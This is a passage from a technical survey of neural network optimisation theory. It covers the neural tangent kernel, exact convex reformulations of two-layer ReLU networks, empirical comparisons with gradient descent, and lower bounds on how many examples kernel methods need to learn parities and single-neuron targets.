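The approximation is good only if the weights stay near their starting values, which they do when the network is wide. In a two-layer network with m hidden units and its output divided by √m, training can spread a given change in the output over all m units, so each weight needs to move only by an amount on the order of 1/√m. As m grows, this movement becomes negligible relative to the starting values, so the gradients hardly change during training. The kernel also stops depending on the random start, because it averages over more random units. Ghorbani and colleagues summarise a series of proofs that gradient descent on the real network converges quickly to a solution close to that of the linear model, provided the width exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of examples and the input dimension.

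In the infinite-width limit, training a network with squared loss amounts to kernel regression with the NTK. The main arbitrariness left comes from f(x; θ₀), the function the network computed before training, part of which survives in the trained model. Lee and colleagues remove it by subtracting the initial predictions, or reduce it by averaging many networks. For fully connected networks, averaging raised accuracy to that of the corresponding kernel, and they attribute the lower accuracy of single networks mainly to this leftover randomness.

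However, Lee and colleagues found that large learning rates and weight decay each break this correspondence, even in wide networks. A large learning rate moves the weights too far for the linear approximation to hold. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty in the NTK model pulls them towards θ₀. Both are common in practice, and both improved accuracy in most of the experiments. Early stopping affects the correspondence less because it acts much like a ridge penalty whose strength is inversely proportional to the training time.

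Lee and colleagues also trained the linear approximation of a finite convolutional network directly, by gradient descent. The problem is convex, yet after more than ten million steps the model still classified under 90% of its training examples correctly. This network averages over pixel positions at the end, which makes some directions in the weights about a thousand times slower to fit than in networks without the averaging. The non-linear network, whose features change as it trains, did not have this difficulty.

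## Neural networks rewritten as convex problems

The models in the previous section are convex because their features stay fixed during training. Training the hidden units can also be a convex problem if the optimisation is over something other than the weights. This approach is most developed for two-layer ReLU networks. Training one has an equivalent convex problem with the same optimal value, and a solution to that problem can be converted into an optimal network. The convex problem is usually far too large to write down, and it can have many solutions.

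### Infinitely many hidden units

Imagine a hidden layer that contains every possible ReLU unit, one for each weight vector w of length 1. Training then only has to decide how much weight to give each unit:

f(x) = ∫ max(0, w·x) dμ(w),

where the signed measure μ records the outgoing weights. An ordinary two-layer network is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on finitely many units. Since f is linear in μ, any loss that is convex in the predictions is also convex in μ. Exchanging two hidden units, which ruled out convexity in the weights, has no effect here, because μ records which units the network has but not their order.

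Zeger and Pilanci trace this formulation to Bengio and colleagues (2005) and Bach (2017), who penalised the total variation of μ, which corresponds to the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights. This gives a lasso with infinitely many features. Bengio and colleagues proved that some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 units, where n is the number of training examples. Their algorithm starts with an empty hidden layer. In each round, it adds the unit that most improves the objective, then re-optimises all the outgoing weights. With the hinge loss, it reaches a global optimum after at most n + 1 rounds.

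The hard part is finding the unit to add, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier to weighted examples. That problem is non-convex and hard in high dimensions, so each step towards solving the convex outer problem may be intractable.

The choice of penalty decides whether such a model can learn features. A ridge penalty on the outgoing weights would give a kernel method. To put a total weight of 1 on a fraction ε of the units, μ needs a density of 1/ε there, so the squared penalty is ε·(1/ε)² = 1/ε, which grows without limit as the weight concentrates. The total variation stays at 1 however concentrated the weight is, so the model can rely on a few well-chosen directions. Bach proved in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* that this lets the model adapt to low-dimensional structure. If the target depends on the input only through a few unknown directions,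 the rate at which the error bound falls with more data depends on the number of those directions, not the full input dimension. Bach did not find a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps this guarantee, and left open whether one exists.

### From activation patterns to a group lasso

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, replaced the infinite problem with an exact finite one. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, each with d entries. With squared loss and weight decay, training a two-layer ReLU network means minimising

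½‖Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, Xwⱼ) − y‖² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (‖wⱼ‖² + aⱼ²)

over the incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ of its m hidden units. Pilanci and Ergen's proof uses duality, but Zeger and Pilanci mention a more direct route, which merges units.

The penalty on a unit is smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled to have equal size, and it then equals λ|a|‖w‖. If we write v = |a|w, the unit contributes max(0, Xv) to the output when a is positive and −max(0, Xv) when a is negative, and it adds λ‖v‖ to the penalty.

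Next, consider the unit's activation pattern, the list of training examples on which it is switched on. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of those examples and a 0 for the others. For all vectors v with this pattern, max(0, Xv) = DXv, which is linear in v. They are the vectors that satisfy

(2D − I)Xv ≥ 0,

or in words, v·x is at least zero on the examples where the unit is on and at most zero on the rest. These inequalities define a convex cone, so the sum of two vectors in the set is also in the set.

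Now take two units with the same pattern and the same sign, with vectors v and v′. A single unit with vector v + v′ has the same pattern, produces the same total output on the training data, and costs no more, because ‖v + v′‖ ≤ ‖v‖ + ‖v′‖. An optimal network therefore needs at most one positive and one negative unit per pattern. If D₁, …, D_P are all the possible patterns, training reduces to minimising

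½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − uᵢ) − y‖² + λ Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖uᵢ‖)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xuᵢ ≥ 0 for every i. This is a group lasso with linear constraints, and it is convex.

A network can be rebuilt by turning each nonzero vᵢ into a unit with incoming weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and outgoing weight √‖vᵢ‖, and doing the same for each nonzero uᵢ with a negative outgoing weight. By the theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value if the original network has at least m\* units, where m\* is the smallest number of nonzero blocks in any solution. m\* is at most n + 1.

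*The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) illustrates the convex rewriting with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and one hidden unit. The network's objective is (1 − a·max(0, w))² + ½(w² + a²), and the convex objective is (1 − v + u)² + v + u with v and u nonnegative. The convex objective has its minimum, 0.75, at v = ½ and u = 0. Converting this solution back into a network gives w = a = 1/√2 and the same objective value.

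Zeger and Pilanci give a slightly larger example, with training inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). There are eight ways to switch three inputs on and off, but the first two lie on the same ray from the origin, so a unit without a bias is either on for both or off for both. Excluding the pattern with everything off, three patterns remain: all three inputs on, only the first two on, or only the third on. The convex problem fits a pair of linear models to each pattern. It has 12 variables in all, and the penalty sets most of them to zero.

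The features in this problem, the columns of D₁X, …, D_PX, depend only on the inputs, so the model is a regression on fixed features, like those in the previous section. Here, however, the features cover every activation pattern a hidden unit could have on the training data. Feature learning becomes feature selection, because fitting the labels under the penalty selects a few of these patterns.

### How many patterns there are

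If X has rank r, the number of patterns satisfies

P ≤ 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k) ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)ʳ,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to r − 1. For 1,000 examples of rank 10, the right-hand bound allows about 4 × 10²⁵ patterns, and the sharper sum in the middle still allows about 5 × 10²¹. Pilanci and Ergen put the cost of a standard interior-point solver at d³r³(n/r)³ʳ operations, up to a constant, which is 10⁶⁶ when d and r are both 10. For fixed r this is polynomial in n, but the exponent is 3r, so with r = 10 doubling the data multiplies the cost by about a billion. Exact solution is realistic only at very low rank. With rank 2, for instance, 1,000 examples allow at most 2,000 patterns.

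This does not contradict the proof that unpenalised training is NP-hard even for a fixed number of inputs. According to Zeger and Pilanci, the same work shows that training takes polynomial time once the network is wider than a critical width, and Pilanci and Ergen's theorem also has a width condition. Width matters because a wide network can use whatever combination of patterns is best, while training a narrow one requires choosing which few to use, which is a combinatorial problem. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) cites proofs that training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit, and that approximating the best error is also hard. Pilanci and Ergen add that width does not remove the exponential dependence on the input dimension, and that no algorithm can unless P = NP.

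*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) notes that requiring sparse weights sharply reduces the number of patterns. If each unit may use only two of the ten inputs in the example above, there are 45 pairs of inputs with at most 2,000 patterns each, so at most 90,000 patterns in total.

### A smaller problem with a harder constraint

Other convex formulations avoid the long list of patterns but are hard to solve for other reasons. In one by Haeffele and Vidal, which Zeger and Pilanci describe, the variables are the network's n predictions on the training data. The penalty on a set of predictions is the smallest weight penalty of any network that produces them. This penalty is convex, but for most networks nobody knows how to compute it.

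Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, optimise over a single square matrix with 2n + d + c rows, whatever the network's width. For each hidden unit, they list its d incoming weights, its c outgoing weights (one per network output), its output on each of the n training examples, and the size of any negative value the ReLU set to zero on each example. Multiplying every pair of numbers in a unit's list gives a matrix, and they add these matrices over all units. Each prediction is the sum over units of the unit's output times its outgoing weight. This sum is an entry of the matrix, so predictions are linear in the matrix.

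The constraint requires the part of the matrix that holds the ReLU's positive and negative parts to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of terms zzᵀ in which each vector z has no negative entries. The set of such matrices is convex, but optimising over it is NP-hard. Prakhya and colleagues therefore relax the constraint, requiring only that the whole matrix be positive semidefinite and that this part have no negative entries. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite programme, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time, and its optimal value is a lower bound on the training objective of a network of any width. On two kinds of synthetic data, the bound was at least 77% of the objective that a network with 300 hidden units reached when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. The objective SGD reached was therefore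 at most about 30% above the optimum.

Recovering a network from the relaxed solution requires a heuristic step. On a diabetes dataset, the recovered network classified 62.5% to 64.6% of the test cases correctly, depending on the penalty, compared with 55.7% to 58.3% for SGD. On 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, reduced to 20 features each, its accuracy was 77.8% to 79.4%, compared with 79.6% to 81.8% for SGD and about 87% for the NTK. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Prakhya and colleagues used the classification threshold that gave the highest test accuracy. Solving the digits problem took between 18 and 43 hours.

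*Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) treats deep linear networks in a similar way. An older method, reduced-rank regression, already finds the optimal linear predictor directly, so the reformulation is useful for describing where the non-convexity comes from rather than for computation.

### Sampling the patterns

In practice, people solve the Pilanci–Ergen problem using only a random sample of patterns. To get each pattern, they draw a vector g with Gaussian entries and record the examples on which g·x ≥ 0. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) prove in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that the sampled problem still yields an optimal network if the sample includes the patterns of an optimal network's units. Otherwise the solution is the best network that uses only sampled patterns, and a new sample can give a different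 one. The random seed is therefore part of the model's specification, as it was with random features.

Wang and colleagues prove that the stationary points where stochastic gradient descent (SGD) settles correspond to global optima of the convex problem restricted to a subset of patterns. Sampling also finds the best network for a subset of patterns, but it fixes that subset without using the labels. In SGD, the patterns change as the weights move to fit the labels.

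Mishkin and colleagues drop the cone constraints, so a unit's weights no longer control when it switches on. Unit i outputs vᵢ·x wherever gᵢ·x ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere, with gᵢ fixed at random. Training this "gated ReLU" model is an ordinary group lasso on fixed features, which is much easier to solve. Without a penalty, its optimal value equals that of the full ReLU problem for some set of patterns. With a penalty, the optimal values differ, because turning a gated unit into ReLU units means writing vᵢ as the difference of two vectors in the cone, which can be much longer than vᵢ.

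Kim and Pilanci bound how much sampling can lose for Gaussian inputs when the ratio of examples to input dimension stays fixed and the dimension is large. With high probability, a sample of order m\* or log n, whichever is larger, gives an objective at most C√(log 2n) times the true optimum, for some constant C. The square root is 2.8 for 1,000 examples and 3.8 for a million. With 1,000 Gaussian examples in 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives a sample size of several thousand patterns, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. However, real data are not Gaussian, and a model whose objective is several times the optimum could be poor. In an experiment with 300 examples in 10 dimensions, the sampled problem did much better than the theorem guarantees. About 30 sampled units were enough to optimise the objective well, although the exact problem has roughly 30¹⁰ variables.

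Even a sampled problem is large for high-dimensional data, since each pattern adds 2d variables, or about 1.6 million for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. *CRONOS* (Feng, Frangella and Pilanci, 2024) presents a solver for problems of this size. It alternates between a least-squares problem, a step that shrinks whole blocks towards zero, and a step that enforces the cone constraints, until the three solutions agree. The least-squares problem takes most of the computation. CRONOS never stores its matrices, because each is X with some rows set to zero or reversed in sign, and it uses a low-rank approximation to speed up the solution. Feng and colleagues prove that the method converges to the global minimum of the convex problem under mild assumptions. They ran it on a single graphics card with data that included ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Earlier convex solvers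 had handled only reduced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Deeper networks

Whether a convex reformulation extends to deeper networks depends on the architecture. Pilanci and Ergen's proof uses the dual problem, a maximisation whose value at any permitted point is a lower bound on the training objective. The duality gap is the difference between the training optimum and the best such bound. This gap is zero for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, so the convex problem has the same optimal value as the training problem.

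Zeger and Pilanci report that the gap is also zero for parallel networks of any depth, which feed the input to many separate deep networks and add up their outputs. For standard networks, in which every layer feeds the whole of the next, the same approach leaves a nonzero gap even with linear activations. A parallel network resembles a two-layer network with whole subnetworks in place of hidden units. Two parallel networks side by side form another parallel network, whose output is the sum of theirs.

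Ordinary weight decay is another obstacle to a convex formulation beyond two layers. Multiplying the weights in all L layers of a ReLU network without biases by t multiplies its output by tᴸ and its penalty by t². Scaling the output by c therefore multiplies the penalty by c^(2/L). With two layers the penalty grows in proportion to c, as a norm does, but with three it grows as c^(2/3), which is not convex. The exact convex problem for three-layer parallel networks uses a different penalty, based on the products of weights along each path from input to output. Its features depend on nested activation patterns, one set for each layer, so it has many more features than the two-layer problem. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) solved an approximate version on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Training on the convex problem converged faster than training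 the network directly and was at least as accurate.

Feng and colleagues handle standard deep networks by giving up convexity in all but the last two layers. When the earlier layers are held fixed, the last two form a two-layer network that CRONOS can train to a global optimum. Their second algorithm, CRONOS-AM, alternates between this convex step and updates to the earlier layers. They report that its validation accuracy matched or exceeded that of tuned standard optimisers on ImageNet and on IMDb, a set of film reviews. The guarantee of a global optimum covers only the convex step. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) applies the two-layer reformulation on top of a pre-trained model.

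### Convex but not unique

The Pilanci–Ergen problem is convex but not strictly convex, so its optimum is not guaranteed to be unique. Some of its multiple solutions are harmless because they describe the same function. Pilanci and Ergen point out that if two blocks of a solution are positive multiples of the same vector, merging them leaves the objective unchanged.

Others are not harmless. In one small example, the training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels 2, 1, 1 and 2. The network has a bias in each hidden unit and one at the output, and weight decay applies only to the weights. With λ = 0.1, the optimal fitted values are 1.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.9. Both the V-shaped function 0.3 + 0.8|x| and a function that stays at 1.1 between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 0.8 on either side have these values. Each takes two hidden units with |a|·|w| = 0.8, so their penalties are equal. No network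 with these fitted values can have a smaller penalty, because the slope has to change from −0.8 to 0.8 somewhere. Both functions are therefore globally optimal, as is every weighted average of them, but at x = 0 one predicts 0.3 and the other 1.1.

The function returned depends on the formulation and the solver. For one-dimensional inputs, Zeger and Pilanci describe an equivalent lasso whose features bend only at training inputs. This lasso could return the flat-bottomed function but never the V-shaped one, because the V bends at 0, which is not a training input. The convex problem can also have exactly one solution, as *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves for a network with one-dimensional inputs and only two activation patterns.

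A small ridge penalty on the blocks vᵢ and uᵢ would again make the solution unique for a given list of patterns, but the problem would no longer have exactly the same optimal value as the network's training problem.

### Convex solvers against gradient descent

In experiments, the clearest advantage of the convex formulation is that it reliably finds the optimum. Pilanci and Ergen fitted five points on a line with SGD from ten random starts. With 8 hidden units, runs got stuck above the optimum that the convex solver found. More runs reached it as the width rose to 15 and then 50, which fits the theory that wide networks have no bad valleys.

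Zeger and Pilanci report two forecasting experiments. The first predicts the trading volume of the New York Stock Exchange from the volume, the Dow Jones return and the volatility at the previous five time steps, with 4,276 training and 1,770 validation examples. Across a range of penalty strengths, convex training had the lowest validation error overall. It also gave the same result from every start, while the results of SGD and Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, varied visibly over five starts. The second experiment predicts the next voltage in an electrocardiogram from the previous three, with 2,393 observations. The researchers tried a grid of learning rates for SGD, but the convex method still reached a lower training objective and predicted the test signal better. Even with three inputs, the upper bound on the number of patterns for this dataset is about 5.7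 million.

Mishkin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using 73 datasets from the public UCI repository with six penalty strengths each, for a total of 438 training problems. On every problem, they used the best of seven step sizes and three random seeds for SGD and Adam. For the gated model, their convex solver finished half the problems about a hundred times faster than either. For the ReLU model, which has cone constraints, their solver was also faster and solved 25% more problems than the best alternative. A commercial interior-point solver often ran out of memory, although it had three times as much as the others.

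Two of the more striking results depend on patterns that SGD had already found. Mishkin and colleagues tried to fit labels generated by a random network with 100 hidden units. Four of ten SGD runs stopped at poor solutions, while every convex run classified all the training examples correctly. But the convex problem contained 100 random patterns plus every pattern that occurred during the SGD runs. Pilanci and Ergen tested three ways of choosing patterns on a small subset of CIFAR-10, and the best one included the patterns of a network trained with SGD. In both cases, SGD did part of the feature learning before the convex solver found the best weights for the resulting features.

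### Does a lower objective mean better predictions?

For a network trained without a penalty, reaching a global minimum guarantees very little about new data. A network wide enough to fit any labels can fit the training set together with extra inputs that carry wrong labels. Its loss on the original training set is then zero, which is a global minimum, yet it is wrong on every extra input. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* that ordinary training can reach global minima that generalise poorly. They trained image classifiers first on random labels and then on the correct ones. Without explicit regularisation, the networks fitted the correct labels but generalised poorly. With regularisation, starting from random labels did not hurt generalisation.

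The Pilanci–Ergen problem is a more sensible target than zero training loss because its penalty on complicated functions rules out many of these solutions. How good its optimum is still depends on the penalty. Mishkin and colleagues found that test accuracy first rose and then fell as they strengthened the penalty, so λ still has to be chosen by validation. A solution short of the optimum may do no worse on new data than the optimum itself.

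Mishkin and colleagues compared test accuracy on 20 UCI datasets, choosing the penalty for each method by cross-validation. For ReLU networks, convex training was the most accurate method on five datasets and tied for first on four, while SGD or Adam did better on the other eleven. Compared with Adam alone, convex training was more accurate on seven datasets, tied on four and less accurate on nine. Most differences were a few percentage points, but some were larger. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, convex training had a median accuracy of 89.9% and Adam had 36.5%, evidently because Adam's optimisation failed. On a dataset of car evaluations, Adam reached 94.8% and convex training 87.8%.

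Their results on images follow the same pattern. On MNIST, the gated model reached 97.6% accuracy with the convex solver, 97.2% with SGD and 98.0% with Adam. On CIFAR-10, it reached 56.4%, 54.3% and 50.1%, respectively. Kim and Pilanci offer a partial explanation for why the differences are usually small. Under their Gaussian assumptions, any stationary point that gradient descent reaches is also within a factor of C√(log 2n) of the global optimum if fewer than half of the network's initial activation patterns change during training and the changes are random. Gradient descent met this condition in their tests on random data and on MNIST.

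## What fixed features cannot learn cheaply

Fixed features can greatly increase the number of examples a convex model needs, although they do not limit what it can represent, as universal kernels show. For some families of targets, every kernel method needs thousands of times more examples than it takes to identify the target. The proof takes only a few lines of linear algebra.

### A subspace too small for its targets

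Hsu (2025) sets out the argument in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, and Barron used a version of it in 1993. By the representer theorem, a kernel method fitted to n examples returns a weighted sum of the n functions k(xᵢ, x). The labels affect only the weights, so the kernel and the training inputs alone determine a subspace W, of dimension at most n, that contains the result.

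Let ⟨f, g⟩ be the average of f(x)g(x) over the input distribution, and call two functions orthogonal if this average is zero. Suppose the target could be any of N functions φ₁, …, φ_N that are orthogonal to one another and have an average square of 1. Let u₁, …, u_r be an orthonormal basis of W. The best approximation to φᵢ within W is its perpendicular projection, which leaves a mean squared error of

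1 − Σₖ ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩².

Now add up the subtracted terms over all N targets. Each uₖ has length 1, so the squares of its components along N perpendicular directions sum to at most 1. There are r basis functions, so the grand total is at most r, and the average error over the targets is at least 1 − r/N. Since r is at most n, a kernel method that guarantees a mean squared error of at most ε on every target needs

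n ≥ (1 − ε)N.

The three axes of ordinary space illustrate the argument. For any plane through the origin, the average squared distance to the three unit vectors along the axes is exactly 1/3. This holds whether the plane contains two of the axes and is perpendicular to the third, or is tilted so that it contains none of them.

Hsu's theorem also covers subspaces drawn at random and, with a weaker bound, targets that are only nearly orthogonal. For a model with D random features, D must therefore be at least (1 − ε)N. Designing a better kernel does not help unless the designer knows which candidate is the target, even if they know the input distribution and all N candidates. A kernel whose only feature is φ₇ learns φ₇ immediately, but it cannot represent any of the others. Choosing among ten kernels by cross-validation gains at most a factor of ten, because the fitted function still lies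 in the combined span of ten subspaces of dimension n.

### Parities

The parity functions are the standard example of such a family. Each input consists of d bits, equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare this to a light bulb with d switches, only k of which work. Flipping a working switch toggles the light, and the learner has to find out which switches work. XOR, from the section on fixed features, is the case d = k = 2. The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that appear in only one of them. This product averages zero over uniformly random inputs, so any two different parities are orthogonal.

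There are 142,506 possible target functions that compute the parity of 5 bits out of 30. Predicting zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on every target, a kernel method needs at least 128,256 examples.

Far fewer examples are enough to identify the correct parity. A wrong parity matches the label of a random noiseless example half the time, so after 24 examples the expected number of wrong candidates that still fit is 142,505/2²⁴, or less than 0.01. Trying every candidate therefore finds the right one from 24 examples more than 99% of the time. In general, the number of examples that is enough to identify the target grows in proportion to k log d, while for fixed k the kernel bound grows as dᵏ.

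Choosing the inputs deliberately does not help a kernel method either. If exactly one of the 30 bits is −1, the label is −1 when that bit belongs to the parity and 1 when it doesn't, so the 30 inputs of this kind are enough to identify any parity without a search. But a kernel method trained on them can only learn functions in a subspace of at most 30 dimensions, so the same bound applies. Hsu points out that other kinds of efficient algorithms can exploit chosen inputs even when some of the labels are wrong.

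The bound is on squared error, not classification error. A model that outputs 0.01 times the correct parity has a mean squared error of 0.98 but never gets the sign wrong. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) explains why comparable bounds for classification are hard to prove. A sufficiently strong bound for any explicit family of targets would also show that certain functions need very large two-layer circuits of threshold gates, which was a long-standing open problem at the time. The paper does prove a smaller gap for classification. If the label is one of the d input bits, about log d examples are enough to identify that bit, while kernel methods need a number proportional to d to reach any fixed error rate below one half.

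### Uniform parities are hard for networks too

It would be wrong to conclude that neural networks learn parities easily. Edelman and colleagues state a lower bound for training by gradient descent when every gradient may contain errors of size up to τ. Estimating gradients to that precision takes about 1/τ² examples. Let the network have p parameters and train for T steps. If

pT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½·C(d, k),

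where C(d, k) is the number of possible parities, then for some parity the weights throughout training are, with probability at least 1 − δ, statistically independent of the target. The network has then learned nothing at all. This happens because any one gradient is almost uncorrelated with most parities, so small errors in it can hide what little signal there is.

For parities of 5 bits out of 30, the right-hand side is 71,253. A network with 1,000 parameters exceeds this in 72 steps, so the theorem does not rule out success. For parities of 10 bits out of 100, the right-hand side is about 8.7 × 10¹².

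The quantities on the left multiply, however, so a network can make up for less of one with more of another. Edelman and colleagues prove that for fixed k, a two-layer network whose width grows as dᵏ can identify the relevant bits from a number of examples that grows only as d². Its hidden units start with random sparse weights, and by chance a few start with weights that make the relevant bits easy to detect. A wider network has more of these units, so width works as a parallel search. But a network in the NTK regime needs on the order of dᵏ examples, however wide it is and however long it trains.

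On uniform inputs, feature learning can reduce the number of examples needed, but the total computation still grows roughly as dᵏ. Researchers widely conjecture that no algorithm that tolerates noisy labels can do much better than trying all subsets of k bits.

### Inputs that contain a hint

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) changes the input distribution to obtain a separation in computation as well. The number of relevant bits, k, is odd and at least 3. In half of the examples, all the bits are uniformly random, as before. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all 1 or all −1, and only the irrelevant bits vary independently. The label in both halves is the parity of the k relevant bits.

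Since the product of an odd number of −1s is −1, the label in the second half equals every relevant bit. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, and each irrelevant bit has none. Because of this difference, the first step of gradient descent gives the relevant bits large, nearly equal weights and the irrelevant bits weights near zero in a sufficient share of the hidden units. These units then respond to the sum of the relevant bits.

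With k = 5, the possible sums are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and their labels are −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1. The label is therefore a zigzag function of the sum, which a few ReLU units can compute. After the first step, the hidden weights hardly change, and the rest of training is close to a convex problem in the output weights.

A model with fixed features can't use the hint, because which bits carry it depends on the target. Daniely and Malach consider any N features with values between −1 and 1 and any weight vector of length at most B. If k is at most d/16, there is a target on which the expected hinge loss is at least

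½ − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2).

For k = 41, reducing the loss to ¼ with a million features requires a weight vector of norm about 780 million. The ½ in the formula comes from the loss on uniform examples, which make up half of the data and on which fixed features do hardly better than always predicting zero.

The guarantee for networks holds only if k grows no faster than the tenth root of d. If the constant were 1, a parity of 7 bits would need about 282 million input bits. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients, averaged over the entire distribution, so it does not bound the number of examples needed. The theorem establishes that the gap eventually exceeds any polynomial in d, but it does not predict the gap at practical sizes.

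An experiment with handwritten digits gives some evidence at a realistic scale. Daniely and Malach trained models to tell whether the sum of a strip of MNIST digits is even or odd. They compared a network with 512 hidden units to three linear models: a version of the network restricted to the NTK regime, random ReLU features and random Gaussian features. With one digit per strip, all four did about equally well. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the linear models were barely better than chance. The random-feature models had only 512 features, so part of their failure may be due to size.

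### One neuron and the degree rule

Parities are artificial, but fixed features also have trouble with a single neuron, f(x) = σ(w\*·x), where w\* is an unknown vector of length 1 and σ is a known function. Ghorbani and colleagues study this target for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions. Under technical conditions on σ, gradient descent on one neuron learns the target from about d log d examples.

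The comparison is with kernels whose value depends only on the inner product of the two inputs, so rotating all the data leaves the kernel values unchanged. For inputs on a sphere, these include polynomial and Gaussian kernels and the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth. Unless σ is a polynomial, a method using such a kernel cannot bring its error to zero with a number of examples polynomial in d.

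If the number of examples lies well between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹ for a whole number l, kernel ridge regression recovers the best approximation to the target by a polynomial of degree at most l, and no rotation-invariant kernel method learns more. With d = 100 and n = 10⁵, which is d²·⁵, the kernel learns only the best quadratic approximation. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single coordinate, but its best quadratic approximation is zero, so at this sample size the kernel should do no better than a constant.

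Counting dimensions shows where the rule comes from. There are 5,151 products of up to two of the 100 coordinates, so 100,000 examples are plenty to fit a quadratic. On the sphere, there are also 171,600 mutually orthogonal cubic functions. A rotation-invariant kernel treats them all alike, so it has to learn all of them at once, and 100,000 examples are too few to span them. Hsu's bound guarantees that the kernel misses at least 42% of these cubic functions on average. The degree rule is stronger, since it implies that the kernel misses practically all of the cubic part of each individual target. But the rule is exact only in the limit of large d, so the transition at d = 100 should be gradual.

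The rule identifies which part of the target the kernel misses but not the size of that part, which can be small. For a single ReLU, the linear and quadratic parts together account for 96.7% of the variance in high dimensions. With 10⁵ examples in 100 dimensions, the kernel's predicted error is thus about 3% of the variance. Because the ReLU has no cubic part, the error will not fall much until the number of examples passes d⁴, or 100 million, and even then 1.4% remains. Whether this error matters depends on the accuracy the task requires.

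Kamath and colleagues extend the single-neuron result to arbitrary fixed features. They show that for Gaussian inputs, approximating every ReLU neuron in a certain family to within a constant squared error requires exponentially many features in d. This family allows weights as large as d³ and offsets as large as d⁴, so a constant error can be tiny relative to the neuron's output.

The number of random features limits what a model can fit, just as the number of examples does. However much data there is, random ReLU features can fit a polynomial of degree l in d dimensions only once their number passes dˡ. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with a quadratic target in 20 to 100 dimensions, and the random-feature model did no better than a constant prediction. The linearised network, which has d parameters per unit, could fit the quadratic but failed in the same way on a cubic target.

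### Targets with a few hidden directions

A multi-index model generalises the single neuron to several directions. The target is f(x) = g(Ux), where the matrix U has r rows, r is much smaller than d, and both g and U are unknown. For example, a medical risk might depend on two weighted combinations of a thousand measurements. If g is a polynomial of degree p, the degree rule implies that a rotation-invariant kernel needs about dᵖ examples, even though only r directions matter. Bach's result from the previous section shows that a convex network can in principle adapt to these directions, though without an efficient algorithm.

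Guarantees for networks trained by gradient descent took longer. In 2020, Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general proof that gradient descent learns such targets, although networks with a constant number of units can approximate them. Work in 2022 proved that about d² examples suffice for a large class. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to d multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d. Every method needs a number of examples at least proportional to d, so only this factor can be improved. The computing time is about d², roughly the time needed to read the data.

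Their algorithm trains the first layer, stops, and then trains the output weights on fresh examples. The hidden weights start out very small, so the network's output is close to zero, and the activation function they assume is approximately quadratic there. Under these conditions, each gradient step multiplies every unit's weight vector, up to scale, by the same matrix,

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i at a prediction of zero. With unlimited data, M would have r nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors would span the hidden directions. With n examples, it also has noise eigenvalues of size about √(d/n).

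Repeated multiplication by a matrix is a standard way to find its leading eigenvectors, known as power iteration. After T steps the noise has shrunk by a factor of (d/n)^(T/2). The weakest hidden direction has shrunk by κᵀ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of the r eigenvalues. Only about 1/√d of a random starting vector lies along any given hidden direction, so the signal outweighs the noise if

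n ≥ κ²·d^(1 + 1/T),

up to a constant. One step therefore needs about d² examples, which is the earlier rate, and two steps need d¹·⁵. But if training goes on too long, every unit turns towards the strongest direction and the network loses the others. To prevent this, n must also exceed roughly d log d·T²κ²ᵀ, which grows with T. The best compromise is a number of steps proportional to √(log d).

Training the output weights is then a convex problem on features that already contain the right directions. In this setting, the only non-convex part is finding a small subspace, which the network does through a process closely related to computing eigenvectors. Algorithms that compute eigenvectors directly also succeed with close to d examples.

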